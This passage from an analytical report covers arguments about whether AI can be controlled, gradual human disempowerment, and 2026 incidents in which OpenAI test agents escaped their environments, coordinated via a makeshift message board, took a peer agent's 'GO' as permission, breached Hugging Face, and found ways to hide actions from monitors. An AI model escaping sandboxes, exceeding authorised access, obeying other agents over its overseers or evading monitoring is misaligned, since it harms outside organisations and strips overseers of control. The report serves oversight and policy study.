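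The proof is sound, but it rules out only a perfect test for all programs, not the safe use of a particular one. It applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence. No checker can determine for every possible program whether it will crash, yet engineers can prove that some flight software won't fail in particular ways, because they wrote it in a form they can check. A checker can also reject any program it can't verify. An operator who always shuts a program down after an hour doesn't need to predict what it would do after that.

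These replies show that control is possible in principle, but not that companies can achieve it. Engineers don't write neural networks in a form that is easy to check, and nobody has a precise definition of harm. A cautious checker might reject every system capable enough to be useful. These are serious practical problems, but Turing's theorem doesn't show they are unsolvable.

Yampolskiy makes a broader case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). One of his arguments is that an AI can't obey the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. This shows only that no machine can follow a contradictory order. It doesn't conflict with the definition by Chin and colleagues, which requires only that people can reach attainable goals.

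Yampolskiy's argument about safety is stronger. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, the car could stop immediately in the middle of a motorway or wait for a safe place. It could also infer that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop, or ignore the request and drive to a gym because it infers that the passenger needs exercise. A car that interprets orders may be safer than one that follows them literally, but it gives the passenger less direct control. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both complete safety and complete control. That is plausible, but people rarely have either with existing technology, and a car that waits for a safe place to stop still gives its passenger a great deal of control.

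Another argument uses cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. People could never match every move of a superintelligence, but they could limit the moves available to it, much as a prison guard can hold a chess grandmaster without understanding chess. The comparison fails once people act on the superintelligence's advice. Ignoring that advice would make it easier to contain, but would leave little reason to build it.

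### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a superintelligence, an AI escaping or a sudden gain in capability. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

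Each step can be reasonable, and every AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink relative to profits, the government gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers. It then has less reason to listen to workers and more reason to avoid offending the companies, which may use their influence to remove limits on further automation.

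As Chin and colleagues summarise this work, disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, ordinary people could become richer but have much less say in how society uses its resources. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while their share of income fell from 60 to 12 per cent, their total income would double. In the absolute case, people could no longer get what they need.

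If people handed 5 per cent of their remaining decisions to AI every year, they would still make 95 per cent of the decisions they started with after one year but only about 36 per cent after 20, and no single year would look like a turning point. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, but they warn that people may find it hard to tell when they lost control.

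The evidence for gradual disempowerment consists mainly of arguments about incentives. Some political scientists think that governments with large oil revenues become less responsive because they depend less on taxes. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may prevent this. People also own companies and vote, and they could use that power to tax AI or reserve some decisions for themselves. AI could also help them, for example by explaining a complicated budget to citizens who have no accountant. These defences work best if people use them early, while institutions still depend on people.

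Tests of individual AI systems wouldn't detect this kind of loss. Operators might see everything their systems did, keep them within their authorised scope and be able to switch any of them off, even though the organisation could no longer work without them. To measure that dependence, a hospital or ministry could practise running without AI and record what went wrong. A ministry that could return to human staff within a week in 2027 but needed a year in 2030 would have lost much of its control, even if every AI system had operated as instructed.

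## The incidents and pauses of 2026

AI agents broke out of their test environments at more than one company in 2026. The records of these incidents show how long developers took to notice a problem and stop it. In the best documented case, in July, agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

### From a note in May to an attack in July

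The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

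The first signs had appeared two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a shared software service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw both around that time, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

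OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes two later chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic that the service crashed. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

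Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI models ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own research systems, which is how it discovered its part in the attack. On 20 July, the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials.

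| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees the message board (about 26 May) | Attack on Hugging Face begins (11 July) | About 46 days |
| Alert that did not lead to a stop (27 June) | OpenAI takes the shared service offline (5 July) | 8 days |
| Agents get back onto the internet (8 July) | Alert that led to the discovery (19 July) | 11 days |
| Attack begins (11 July) | OpenAI links it to its own agents (20 July) | 9 days |
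| Alert that led to the discovery (19 July) | OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | 1 day |
| OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | It stops all training and use of the main model (25 July) | 5 days |

Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they began to contain it within about a day. The long delays came earlier, when people missed or misjudged the signs. On 27 June staff had the right information and could have stopped the run, so a faster off switch would have made no difference. The company also had trouble keeping track of its models. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, after reporting that all of that family's work had stopped.

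Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside review for METR and Redwood Research, published after six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that about 1,200 agents were involved in the message board. OpenAI had asked the reviewers to cover only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune points out in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the signs that OpenAI missed in May and June, and the company's response after 19 July. The published dates don't flatter OpenAI, which makes them more believable, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other warnings.

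### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the model did both outside its assigned task. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. In July OpenAI described a similar change in another new model. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their test environment, but this one often looked for a way around those limits.

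Agents also took instructions from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not call for harming real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. People had set the original goal, but for several days these agents influenced how they pursued it more than any person did.

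This was a serious failure of control, but it is not evidence that AI progress was sustaining itself. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing they did produced a better model.

Before the incident, OpenAI ran monitors that read the models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

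The company's new rule for responding to alerts deals more directly with what went wrong on 27 June. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so a rule like this would have favoured stopping if the system had ranked it as severe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring at this level adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

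### The Medicare portal and the wider search

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly compared with another case, in which an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The developer learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Between 10 and 40 of those days passed after the developer knew. Even the shortest possible delay was twice the five-day limit in the European Union's code of practice, though the code may not have applied to this case. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. A slow warning matters because the affected organisation can't look for stolen data or fix the security gap until somebody tells it.

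After July, OpenAI began searching its records for other unauthorised activity by its agents. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The number suggests that the company had been missing much of what its agents did, but it doesn't show how serious the incidents were, since a failed login attempt and a data theft might both count.

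### What the companies stopped

Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their most important work in the second half of 2026. The table compares their three main pauses.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | A decision to require higher standards, without an incident |
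| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days | At least six weeks, until January |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Security tests | Smaller-scale research |
| Terms for resuming | Tighter isolation and monitoring | No internet access during frontier training | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

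OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold then. OpenAI restarted the largest one on 28 August. It resumed other work case by case and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the changes as a general tightening of standards for more capable models, not just a reaction to the attack.

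OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen and test its research systems, but in September an agent in training got onto the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. During the second pause, the company had teams of agents look for other ways out. It had kept a few connections open for services such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some would have let agents escape their test environments and communicate with one another.

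OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said in a statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the fixes. The pauses therefore led to repairs, but the best evidence that the repairs are sufficient still comes from OpenAI itself.

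In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision kept the model from the public but did not halt research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, so delaying a release would not have prevented that attack.

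In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. A month later, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that over the summer it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Stopping evaluations also has a drawback for safety, because a company that doesn't test a model's hacking ability knows less about which safeguards it needs.

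Anthropic's later pause is different because it came before training and no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait until at least January to begin pretraining its next model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that the delay would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language report from UA.News, says Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

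Globaia reports a pace of 29 points a year for Anthropic's own capability index, which comes to about three points in six weeks. The actual loss should be smaller, because other research continues and Anthropic can still improve its existing models. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company hasn't made enough progress by January, so the length of the delay was still unknown in early December.

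### From company promises to rules for everyone

Anthropic made this decision nine months after it dropped a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, under the safety policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Outsiders could have judged the company against the old commitment. The November delay may be just as cautious in practice, but it depends on what Anthropic's managers think of the risks and the competition at the time.

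The industry's first joint commitments did not remove this weakness. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic adopted the measure on outside evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

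OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company therefore wants shared standards, including its proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI hasn't specified what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

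In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks for legislation that would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it, and would let a regulator block the release of models it considered too dangerous. He also wants the law to restrain the pace of progress, either by capping the computing power companies use to make AI more capable or by forbidding them to train or release models above a certain level without the right safeguards. He prefers the second option.

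### A speed limit on the feedback loop

To limit recursive self-improvement, Amodei proposes that companies initially wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait, and safety work would be partly exempt. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

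The comparison is apt because the wait lengthens the loop's generation time. Its effect depends on how long a round already takes.

| Length of a round without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 8 per cent longer | 50 per cent longer |
| One month | 47 per cent longer | 4 times as long |
| One week | 3 times as long | About 14 times as long |

A 14-day wait would hardly affect a company that produces a major new model twice a year. But if AI research sped up so much that each round took a week, the same wait would slow the loop to a third of its speed. A fixed wait would therefore have the most effect when people need it most, without anyone having to detect the acceleration first. It would also set a minimum length for each round, which Ord showed is enough to rule out a finite-time singularity.

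Growth could still be very fast. A 90-day wait allows four rounds a year, and the rule does not limit how much a model improves in each. The company could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait. The biggest loophole is the phrase "much more capable", because a company might divide one large improvement into ten small ones, none of which would trigger the wait. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait, using a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

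### The arguments over slowing down

The case for slowing down rests partly on what the incidents revealed. OpenAI's oversight of its agents was weeks behind events, and the company found many of its security weaknesses only after it stopped to look for them. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last. These findings are a good argument for pausing when safeguards fail, but a weaker one for slowing AI development in general, because a company could fix its test environments without giving up the rest of its research.

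A broader argument starts from the possibility that AI progress will begin to sustain its own acceleration, which would leave companies less time to repair each failure before more capable models arrived. Nobody has shown that this is happening yet, but rules take time to write and would be most useful if they were in place beforehand. However, acting early would delay medical and scientific advances, possibly to prevent a runaway acceleration that would never have happened.

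Critics also question the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most voters are wary of the industry. Reed Albergotti of Semafor adds that slower progress could save the leading companies money, because each new model costs far more than the last. Nvidia, whose chief executive opposes a slowdown, would lose chip orders if companies built fewer new models. These interests are a reason to look closely at which companies a law would cover, though they don't determine whether slowing down is a good idea. Amodei wants the law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and would let regulators set the threshold.

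Competition is the most serious objection to one company pausing alone. If company A is three months ahead of company B and both progress at the same speed, a six-week pause by A leaves the world's best model six weeks behind where it would have been. If A pauses for six months, B takes the lead after three, so the field is delayed by only three months. A pause by the leading company can't delay the field by more than its lead. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's six-week delay uses up a large part of any lead it has.

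Companies could avoid this by pausing together, but an agreement between competitors to produce less might break competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law would settle that question and bind unwilling companies, but it would not bind developers in other countries. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a long halt in the United States alone would delay the field by a year at most, and a longer delay would require China to slow down too.
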